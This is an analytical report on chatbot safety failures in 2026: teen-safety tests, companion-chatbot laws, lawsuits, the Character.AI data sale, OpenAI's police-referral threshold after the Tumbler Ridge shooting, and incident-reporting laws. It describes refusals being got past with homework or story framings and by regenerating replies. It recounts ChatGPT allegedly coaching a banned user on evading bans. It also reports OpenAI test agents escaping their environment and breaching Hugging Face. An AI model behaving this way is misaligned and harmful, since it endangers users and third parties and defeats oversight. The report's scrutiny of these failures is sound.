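A year later, two outside groups tested ChatGPT as teenagers use it. One of them, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, judged ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk". Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reported that the product failed in five key areas during extensive testing. OpenAI cannot easily dismiss Common Sense Media as hostile, because they have worked together on training for teachers.

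The second group was CCDH, which had also counted Grok's sexualised images. It changed its name in 2026 to the Center for Countering Digital Harm. The blogger Markus Brinsa describes its method in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*. The researchers registered four accounts for 13-year-olds, in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada, and linked each to a parent's account. From each account, they asked 30 questions about eating disorders, drugs, and suicide and self-harm, starting a new conversation for each one.

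They judged 49 of the 120 first answers (41 per cent) harmful. They then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the other 71, often telling ChatGPT that the question was for homework or a story. Another 49 of these produced a harmful answer, leaving 22 of the 120 attempts that did not.

| Stage of the test | Attempts | Harmful answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 120 | 49 | 41% |
| Further questions after a safe first answer | 71 | 49 | 69% |
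| Either stage | 120 | 98 | 82% |

OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that researchers do not apply this method consistently across AI products. That is a reasonable objection to ranking companies by the test, but it doesn't rebut the finding about ChatGPT. The results don't show how often an ordinary teenager gets a harmful answer, because CCDH chose difficult subjects and kept pressing for answers. CCDH also used its own judgment of what was harmful, and sometimes included answers that listed crisis services alongside the dangerous information.

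The gap between 41 per cent and OpenAI's 9 per cent is too large for disagreements between graders alone to explain. But the tests covered different subjects, and different models a year apart. OpenAI could narrow the disagreement by having its clinicians grade CCDH's 120 first answers and publishing the result.

CCDH also checked whether OpenAI alerted the parents. The British and Irish parents got a warning within 15 minutes of the researchers first raising suicide or self-harm. The American and Canadian parents got none in at least five days of monitoring. No parent got an alert about eating disorders, although the researchers had judged half the first answers on that subject harmful.

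Four accounts are too few to estimate how often alerts fail, but Common Sense Media's testers saw a similar pattern. They received alerts only on older accounts with weeks of sensitive history, while new accounts could discuss suicide or self-harm for up to an hour without triggering an alert. OpenAI may want more evidence before it alarms a family, and parents would soon ignore a system that sent an alert after every question about a school health lesson. But waiting for more evidence is a poor fit for a sudden crisis. OpenAI should at least tell parents that a new account may produce no alert, because parents who expect one may take silence as reassurance.

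### What the laws on companion chatbots require

California's SB 243, one of the first laws on companion chatbots, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines these as chatbots that give humanlike replies and can meet a person's social needs. The law excludes customer service bots and some video game characters, but its definition is broad enough that it probably covers general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

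Operators must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could think otherwise. They may not run it without a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts that includes referring users to crisis services, and they must publish that procedure. From July 2027, they must report the number of these referrals to California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year.

Users the operator knows are minors get more protection. At least every three hours, the chatbot must remind them that it is not a person and that they should take a break. The operator must also take reasonable steps to stop it from producing sexually explicit images for them or urging them to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

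SB 243 would have forced Meta to address the chatbot that claimed to be real. But its wording does not clearly forbid romantic conversation with a child, as long as the chatbot avoids explicit images and does not urge the child to do anything sexual. The reminder it requires every three hours is also a mild measure, since a teenager who used a chatbot for 14 hours a day, as Allan Brooks may have averaged, would see four reminders a day.

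The word "knows" may also make the law stricter on companies that try to find out their users' ages than on those that don't. A company that never checks will know of few minors, but once OpenAI's age-prediction software has classed someone as under 18, OpenAI can hardly claim not to know.

On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher bill that would have kept minors from using any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. He feared it would amount to a ban. New York has had a narrower law since November 2025. It requires a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and regular reminders to all users, including adults, that the chatbot is not human.

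Congress could override these laws. In May 2026, 44 attorneys general wrote to oppose the KIDS Act, a federal bill that would replace state chatbot rules with national ones they considered ineffective. They wanted federal law to set "a floor, not a ceiling", according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Don't Call It Kids' Safety if Kids Aren't Safe* (2026). AI companies have a fair argument for a single national standard, since 50 different sets of rules are costly to follow, but it would be more persuasive if that standard were at least as strict as California's. The attorneys general have also asked for measures that SB 243 does not contain. In a 2025 letter to 13 companies, they called for safety testing, clear warnings and procedures for recalling a faulty chatbot, according to the State of Connecticut.

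### Where the lawsuits stood in December 2026

The suits against OpenAI multiplied during 2026. In January, a San Francisco judge ordered 13 cases, including the Raines', to be coordinated so that they could share evidence and legal rulings. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that one plaintiffs' lawyer objected. The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) also covers Brooks's case and that of Amaurie Lacey, the teenager among the November plaintiffs. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that there were about two dozen suits by July and that lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more.

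Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 cases as of 1 December. One of the newest involves Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father, Charbel Habib, alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical conversations and neither ended them nor alerted anyone when he spoke of suicide. He told KQED, for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the chatbot had led his son to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer.

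Mathias died after OpenAI had introduced parental controls, updated GPT-5, begun predicting users' ages and retired GPT-4o. If his father's account is accurate, those changes were not enough to protect him. It would help to know whether OpenAI's software had classed him as a minor and whether his account was linked to a parent's. His father says the family never worried about ChatGPT, which suggests that controls that rely on parents being worried would not have protected him.

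The coordinated cases depend partly on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would mean that strict product liability does not apply and the families must prove negligence. The families argue that choices such as putting emotional closeness ahead of safety are design defects. Conway's 2025 ruling helps them, but it came from a federal court in Florida and does not bind the California state court hearing their cases.

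Eight attorneys general made a different argument when they sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October, following Florida in June. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that OpenAI told parents and the public that its products were safe when they were not. They cite, among other things, the age ratings of 12 and 13 that OpenAI gave its app. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. To win on the main charge, a state would have to show that OpenAI's claims were misleading, but it may not have to prove that a chatbot caused any particular death. OpenAI's own documents could be decisive.

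| Case | Court | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia and other families against Character.AI and Google | Several courts, Garcia's in Florida | Settled in January on undisclosed terms |
| The Raines and 32 others against OpenAI | San Francisco Superior Court | One judge, Ethan Schulman, oversees all 33; the parties dispute whether ChatGPT is a product |
| Estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, against OpenAI | Federal court in San Francisco | The judge is letting it continue alongside the state cases |
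| Nine states against OpenAI | Each state's own courts | Filed in June and October |
| Character.AI's bankruptcy | Federal bankruptcy court in Delaware | Hearing on the sale due on 7 and 8 December |

Judge Richard Seeborg doubted that the state proceedings would settle every issue in the Soelberg case. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes his reasoning that a design that leads a user to harm someone else is not necessarily the same as one that leads him to harm himself.

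### Character.AI sells its users' conversations

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets an American company reorganise or sell its assets under a court's supervision. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) reproduces the court's notice of the planned sale. Harrison Dupré reports that, in addition to facing lawsuits and large legal bills, the company was spending far more on running its chatbots than it earned.

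The assets for sale included users' conversations. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the states counted more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The buyer would also get location data and the risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged, which a company creates to protect people in danger.

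Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm set up in Delaware the day before Character.AI chose it, made the opening bid of $10 million. Its offer depended on a court order transferring users' chats without asking for their consent again (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, after the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the bid (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

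Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to Character.AI's bankruptcy sale. They argued that the company had promised not to sell users' data, that the contract didn't limit what the buyer could do with it, and that the platform could not be sold without the safeguards that state chatbot laws require. Their court papers quote a message from a Character.AI "therapist" that consumer groups had tested: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*).

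Character.AI announced the auction result on 2 December. Smirks and Pangs won with a bid that the company valued at more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said it was not selling data to a data buyer, because the new owner would keep the service running and users would keep their chats. It also said the buyer would not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any associated data.

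Excluding minors' accounts is a real concession, since the package still included them two days before, but it appears to leave gaps. The states had objected to the sale of any chats that people wrote as minors, and a user who confided in a chatbot at 15 and has since turned 18 now has an adult's account, as does a 13-year-old who gave a false date of birth. The sale also includes adults' conversations with "therapist" characters.

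The court has appointed a privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises on whether a sale respects users' privacy, and the judge still has to approve the deal. Jones wanted the judge to pause the sale until someone had established how Character.AI built its models and whether it had the right to use the data they were trained on. Delay would cost the creditors money, because users gradually leave a bankrupt service. But mistakes would be hard to correct after the sale, because even if the buyer deletes a chat it should not have received, a model trained on that chat may retain some of its contents.

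## When should a company report a user to the police?

In June 2025, OpenAI banned a Canadian teenager who had been using ChatGPT to imagine mass murder. Some staff wanted to tell the police, but managers decided against it. On 10 February 2026, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

A company's referral threshold is the level of apparent danger at which it reports a user to the police. If the threshold is too high, the company doesn't report people who go on to kill, and if it is too low, police visit the homes of people who were only writing fiction or asking for help.

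### The account that OpenAI banned

Much of what the public knows about the conversations comes from a complaint that survivors and victims' relatives amended on 8 December 2026. The plaintiffs chose what to include from about 29,000 messages. According to ABC News' *Canadian school shooter explored violent fantasies with ChatGPT and got little pushback* (2026), the complaint says that Jesse Van Rootselaar was 17 when she began describing torture and killing to ChatGPT in December 2024. In the conversations that led to the ban, she said she wanted to kill more people than the 168 who died in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, and she outlined an idea for bombing a shopping centre. ChatGPT refused at first, then wrote a minute-by-minute story of an attack with her as the main character.

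OpenAI's software flagged the account and sent it to staff. About a dozen employees reviewed it and some wanted to contact the Canadian police, according to Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026), a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Edelson represents the Raine family and was looking for clients in Tumbler Ridge, so it has an interest in the story. But OpenAI has confirmed that its software flagged the account, that staff reviewed it, and that the company decided not to refer it to the police.

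Two days after the ban, she signed in with a second account and told ChatGPT that OpenAI had closed the first one for violent content. The complaint says the chatbot then coached her on how to avoid another ban. She wrote that she had a large gun collection and plans for a "mass casualty" event, and asked how likely she was to commit murder. ChatGPT told her that forensic clinicians would see the traits she listed as signs of very high risk.

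Some news reports said that she opened the second account after the ban, but the complaint says she had created it more than a year earlier. OpenAI's system for catching banned users looks for people who try to create new accounts, and such a check would miss an account that already existed. OpenAI found the second account only after the police had released her name.

On 10 February, she shot dead her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. At the local secondary school she killed five pupils, aged 12 and 13, and a teacher's aide, and wounded 27 other people before killing herself.

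OpenAI says in its defence that ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of her requests and advised her in 500 messages to get professional help, ABC News reported. The refusals show that the safeguards often worked, but the figure is also awkward for the company because very few users can have run into that many, so even a simple count might have brought the second account to a reviewer's attention. According to the complaint, she often got past a refusal by pressing the button that generates a new reply. The Wall Street Journal's *The Red Flags OpenAI Ignored Before a Mass School Shooting* (2026) also found that she had pushed past refusals, and that she had planned violence or imagined mass shootings in dozens of chats.

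### What OpenAI told Canada

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) and reports from other outlets made the ban public ten days after the shooting. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa. CP24 (2026) reported that he and three other ministers met them on 24 February and expressed their "disappointment".

Two days later, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, replied in a letter that in June the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold (O'Leary, 2026). The threshold at the time was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

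O'Leary said OpenAI had changed its criteria "several months ago", with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. Reviewers must still find an imminent and credible risk, but they can now do so even if the user has not told ChatGPT the target, means or timing of an attack. Outside experts help with difficult cases.

She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on how sensitive the automatic flags are. In April, Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

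### Would the new rule have caught her?

O'Leary's letter says that under the new rule OpenAI "would refer the account banned in June 2025" if it discovered the account today. This is plausible, because some staff who read the conversations wanted to report them even under the old, stricter rule, and a more flexible rule would have strengthened their case.

But OpenAI made the claim when it already knew that the user had killed eight people, and nobody reading those chats now can set that knowledge aside. The company has not published the criteria in enough detail for outsiders to apply them. It could test the claim by removing the names from a few hundred old cases, including this one, and giving them to reviewers who don't know how any of them ended. The test would also show how many harmless people the company would report to the police under the new rule.

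The change in the criteria may not address what went wrong in June either. If the complaint is accurate, the flagged conversations already included a type of target (a shopping centre) and a means (a bomb), and seem to have lacked only the timing. Deciding whether she meant it was probably harder, since much of the material was written as a story. A reviewer who thinks a conversation is fiction will not see a credible risk in it, whether or not the criteria require a date.

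The claim also covers only the first account. O'Leary dated the new rule to several months before her letter, so it was very probably in force while Van Rootselaar was still using the second account. According to the complaint, Van Rootselaar had a conversation with ChatGPT titled "School Shooting Timing" on the day of the attack. The rule did not help with the second account because nobody at OpenAI had connected it with her, and a better referral threshold helps only with accounts that reach a reviewer.

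### From an automatic flag to a police officer

OpenAI's classifiers check text, images and audio as people use ChatGPT. *Helping people when they need it most*, which OpenAI published two months after the ban, describes how the software sends a conversation to "a small team trained on our usage policies" when it detects a user who seems to be planning to hurt others. These reviewers can ban the account.

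They also consider whether to tell the police, a separate decision with a higher threshold. A user can break the rules on violent content without being dangerous, so most bans should not lead to a referral. Difficult cases go to specialists and sometimes, as in June 2025, to company leaders. If OpenAI refers a case, it gives the relevant account data to the police, who decide what to do with it.

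Whether a conversation is reported to the police depends on two thresholds. Engineers set the first in the software, which controls how many conversations people read. Policy staff set the second, which controls how many of those the company reports. Loosening the second does little good if the first is wrong or if reviewers have too much to read.

The reviewers may well have too much to read. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" that faces millions of messages and cannot keep up. Overwork would help explain how a second account could go unread for eight months, but it does not explain the decision about the first account, which about a dozen people had looked at.

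### A hundred false alarms for every real one

False alarms could inflate OpenAI's count of users in crisis, and they are a much bigger problem in a search for people planning violence, who are far rarer. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that a chatbot has 1 billion users and 1,000 of them are planning violence. A detector catches 99 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.01 per cent of everyone else:

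0.99 × 1,000 = 990 correct flags

0.0001 × 999,999,000 ≈ 100,000 false flags

Only about 1 flag in 100 is correct. The rest might involve crime writers, history students, people who play violent games, and angry people who would never hurt anyone.

Reading 101,000 flagged conversations at ten minutes each would take almost 17,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for ten people. If that many were flagged every week, the company would need more than 500 reviewers.

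The reviewers then have to choose which cases to refer to the police. Suppose under a strict rule, which requires clear evidence of a plan, they refer 30 per cent of the real planners they see and 0.1 per cent of the harmless people, while under a looser rule they refer 90 per cent and 2 per cent.

| Reviewers' rule | Planners reported | Planners missed | Harmless people reported |
|---|---|---|---|
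| Strict | 297 | 703 | 100 |
| Loose | 891 | 109 | 2,000 |

The looser rule finds 594 more planners and sends the police to 1,900 more harmless people, or about three for each extra planner. Many people would accept that if a visit meant a polite conversation, but far fewer would if it meant armed officers at the door. The right threshold therefore depends partly on how the local police behave, which a company in San Francisco would find hard to judge.

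OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police between July and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). This is the only real figure the company has published. If ChatGPT still had the 800 million weekly users it had a year earlier, this was about one referral for every 4 million users, so referrals are still very rare. OpenAI gave no number for any earlier quarter, so readers cannot tell whether the new rule has increased referrals. It also did not say what the referrals led to.

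The company has promised to publish a Community Safety Report early in 2027, covering July to December 2026, and a new one twice a year after that. The most useful numbers would be how many referrals led the police to a real danger, and how many users turned out to be violent after reviewers had decided not to refer them.

### The families' case

Seven families of victims sued OpenAI in federal court in California. In September, 30 more plaintiffs, including school staff and pupils, joined them, as *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reported. The plaintiffs accuse the company of negligence for not reporting the shooter's conversations.

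Their argument resembles a duty that California places on therapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's highest court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens another person must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. OpenAI is not a therapist, its reviewers never met Van Rootselaar, and the flagged conversations do not seem to have named a particular victim. But the reviewers had her plans in her own words, while many therapists have less to go on, and OpenAI was confident enough of the danger to close the account.

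The families' best evidence is that some staff wanted to tell the police before anyone knew what would happen. That evidence would be stronger if staff rarely made such requests. If they asked for a police report every week and almost none of those users went on to hurt anyone, the managers' decision would look more reasonable. Only OpenAI's internal records can show how often staff asked and what happened in those cases.

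Even a prompt report might not have prevented the attack. In the Tarasoff case, the therapist asked the campus police to detain his patient. They questioned the patient and let him go, and he later killed the woman he had threatened. Still, a report in June 2025 would have given the Canadian police eight months to speak to Van Rootselaar and find out about her guns.

Besides OpenAI's failure to report the shooter, the amended complaint alleges that ChatGPT helped her 3D-print a high-capacity magazine, according to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies*. If that is true, OpenAI is also responsible for its model's responses, and reporting her to the police would not have changed that.

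OpenAI wants the cases moved to British Columbia, arguing that they raise questions about the province's policing, mental health care, schools and gun laws, and that the witnesses are there (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 18 September 2026). The argument is partly reasonable, but the evidence about the decision in June is more likely to be at OpenAI's headquarters. The province doesn't seem to want the cases moved there either. On 21 September, its attorney general announced that it was also suing OpenAI in California (Mall, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*, 2026). Eby had blamed the new lawsuits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation, which he called "inexcusable and disgraceful" (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

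### The case against reporting more

People tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else, and a company can find the dangerous messages only by scanning everyone's chats with software and having staff read some of them. Users cannot easily tell who reads which messages, or why. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents to show that people were also reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of the prompts contained sensitive personal information. That work is separate from safety review, but it makes it harder for OpenAI to reassure users that staff read private chats only when someone may be in danger.

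Monitoring introduced in response to a horrifying case can also spread to lesser ones. Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers* notes that people have used child safety as a "cudgel" to weaken privacy protections before. A company that scans for mass shootings could use much the same software to scan for drug use or illegal protest, and some governments would ask it to.

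According to Edelson, OpenAI gave another reason for caution in February, telling the Globe and Mail that referring users too often could cause "distress" to a young person if officers arrived unannounced. The risk is real, because a police visit can badly frighten someone in a mental health crisis, and in some cases officers have shot the person they came to check on. Still, "distress" sounds minor compared with eight deaths, and families were bound to resent the word.

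Users may also stop asking for help. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may tell a chatbot first, and a good reply could persuade them to see a doctor. If they expect to be reported to the police, they may say nothing, or move to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company can see what they write. It is hard to say how many people would do this, but OpenAI estimates that more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal intent in ChatGPT, so even a small fall in trust would affect many people who are no danger to others.

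These are good reasons not to report every violent fantasy, but they are weaker in Van Rootselaar's case because several people had already read her conversations by the time the company considered telling the police. The remaining downside of reporting her was a possible police visit to a teenager who had described killing more than 168 people.

The ban was arguably the worst available compromise. OpenAI let her know it had noticed her without informing anyone who could have helped or stopped her. It also lost the ability to monitor what she wrote on that account.

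OpenAI's newer measures carry some of the same risk. On 30 October 2026, it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically if a user seemed fixated on violence, and that it might pause the user's account if this continued. It is also limiting what ChatGPT tells users about past mass attacks. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these limits apply to users of all ages. Ending a chat prevents ChatGPT from describing another massacre, but the user may carry on elsewhere.

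Another change gives OpenAI an option between reporting a user to the police and telling no one. Since July, its alerts to parents with linked accounts have covered violence as well as self-harm, so it tells them when it closes a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. An alert would not help if the parent were the person in danger, and Van Rootselaar's mother was one of her first two victims.

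### One threshold for every company

Other companies leave themselves similar room for judgement. Google's policy on government requests has long allowed it to give information to an agency if it reasonably believes this could prevent a death or serious physical harm. Meta's rules for its social networks commit it to working with the police when it sees a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety. Neither company wrote these rules mainly for chatbots. As worded, both rules allow the company to report a danger that is real but not immediate, which OpenAI's old rule seemed to exclude. However, neither rule specifies how much evidence is enough.

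Eby argued in February that AI companies can't be trusted to set their own thresholds, and asked the federal government for a national minimum. Solomon said "all options are on the table". A common rule would stop companies from competing for users by promising to report less. It would also let a court judge a company's decision against a standard the company had not written.

A legal minimum could lead companies to report too much, though. A company that risks a fine for each missed case but no penalty for a false alarm will report almost everything, and the police would then face the 100-to-1 problem that reviewers face now. US law already requires companies to report child sexual abuse material, but software can match much of that material against databases of known images, and no such database exists for intentions. If Canada sets a threshold, it would do better to have companies send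 their reports to a specialist team that includes mental health workers, so that the first person to contact a troubled teenager need not be a police officer.

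## Who must be told about an incident, and how soon?

A company has more reason to stay quiet about an incident than about a user it could report to the police, because the incident is its own failure. Some governments now require companies to report. California's SB 53 has required developers of the largest models to report certain incidents since January 2026, and the EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty. New York's RAISE Act will add another on 1 January 2027.

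### Three laws compared

Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must tell the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) about any "critical safety incident". Much of that definition depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

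A company must report any harm that results from such a risk. It must also report if someone is hurt or killed because of a loss of control over a model, or because an intruder stole or altered the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Even if no one is harmed, it must report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless the developer was running a test designed to provoke this behavior.

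The RAISE Act uses almost the same definition (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The main difference is that companies have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as a marked departure. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report these incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice, which companies may sign to help show that they comply, sets the deadlines in days. Meta declined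 to sign it in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the deadlines.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies must report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
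| Recipient | Cal OES, or a suitable authority such as the police for the 24-hour reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority for the 24-hour reports | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | A yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | A yearly anonymised summary from 2028 | No regular publication of individual reports |
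| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days run from when the company discovers a critical safety incident, so a company that is slow to decide what it has found gains time. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) mostly prevents this. Its 72 hours can also start when the company learns enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, even if it has not yet reached that conclusion.

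A report in California or New York needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and a note on whether the company was using the model internally. The company can choose to send more later. The EU's code calls for an analysis of the cause, regular updates and a final report.

The American fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million in the EU and $1 million in California. But California's SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, requires large developers to send Cal OES regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, and protects some staff who report dangers.

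Almost everything a company sends stays confidential. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page explains how to submit reports, but nobody can obtain them through a public records request. CalMatters (2025) explained that officials may share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed. California's legislature argued that publication could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to keep an unrepaired security flaw secret, but a weaker one for permanently withholding the company's name. Without the name, readers of the yearly summary cannot compare the report with what the company told the public. Cal OES's first summary is due to the legislature on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

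### Most chatbot harms fall outside the American laws

Few of the failures that have hurt chatbot users would qualify as critical safety incidents. The table applies each definition as if it had been in force at the time. Several answers are uncertain because no court has interpreted these laws.

| Event | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | No | Perhaps, as a breach of fundamental rights law |
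| Grok's sexualised images of real people | No | Perhaps, on the same ground |
| The flattering version of GPT-4o | No | Only if it seriously harmed someone's health |
| A teenager's suicide after months of conversations | Probably not | Probably, if the chatbot contributed to the death |
| The Tumbler Ridge shooting | Probably not | Perhaps, if ChatGPT contributed to the deaths |

The Tumbler Ridge attack killed or wounded 35 victims, which is below California's threshold regardless of what ChatGPT contributed. The 24-hour rule wouldn't have required OpenAI to call the police about the shooter either, because it covers a danger to life only when the event already counts as a critical safety incident.

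A suicide could count as a reportable incident under California's SB 53 if a court accepted that the chatbot was out of control. The law does not define "loss of control", but the phrase normally refers to a model that its developer cannot direct or stop, whereas OpenAI could have withdrawn GPT-4o at any time.

Lowering the reporting threshold from 50 people to five would make few of these cases reportable, because chatbots mostly harm people one at a time. The flattering version of GPT-4o could have badly harmed hundreds of users in separate conversations without any single incident being large enough to report. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* also criticises the high threshold and says it is unclear what officials will do with the reports.

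Other laws fill some of the gaps, such as those that require reports of child sexual abuse material and, in California, counts of referrals to crisis services. But the counts don't include what a chatbot told a user before or after a referral.

### Databases that depend on the news

Two public incident databases cover ordinary chatbot harms, but neither can make a company hand over its records. The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors group articles about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to find incidents in news coverage.

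Most entries in AI incident databases start with a news report. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025, but a database built from news reports could not have recorded that decision until February 2026. The totals are also hard to interpret. If the number of recorded incidents doubles in a year, AI may have done twice as much harm, or twice as many reporters may have been writing about it. A silly answer from a famous chatbot can attract dozens of articles, while a conversation that worsens someone's psychosis may go unreported unless a relative speaks out.

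News reports are an especially poor source for near misses, since there is no victim to call a reporter. American pilots, by contrast, have been able to report close calls to NASA in confidence since the 1970s, and NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has asked AI companies to do something similar, according to The Decoder. It wants them to keep a systematic log of cases in which their agents misbehave and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by outsiders. METR had already documented dozens of such cases across the major companies. OpenAI's best-known incident of 2026 shows why a log would be useful, because the company's staff had seen early signs of trouble weeks before anyone outside was harmed.

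### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into outside systems, mainly those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
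|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to similar activity in a hacking test; the staff on call advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, repaired it and restarted the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
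| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a breach by an unknown attacker |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate, connect its agents with the breach and tell Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its report, and METR and Redwood Research published theirs |

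Hugging Face had told the police and the public by 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. KQED reported that the company's notice described more than 17,000 automated actions within a few hours but did not name a culprit. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

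OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it worked out what had happened and told everyone else the next day, faster than any of the three laws would have required. But about eight weeks earlier, staff had first seen agents doing things they should have been unable to do. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had both missed warnings and failed to act on them.

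The most serious failure was probably on 27 June. The alert worked, and the responders traced it to the right test and understood that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages, but they let the test continue. When the same service failed a week later, the leaders of the response did not know that agents had used it to exchange messages or why that mattered. OpenAI told the software's maker about a security flaw on 6 July and resumed testing the next day.

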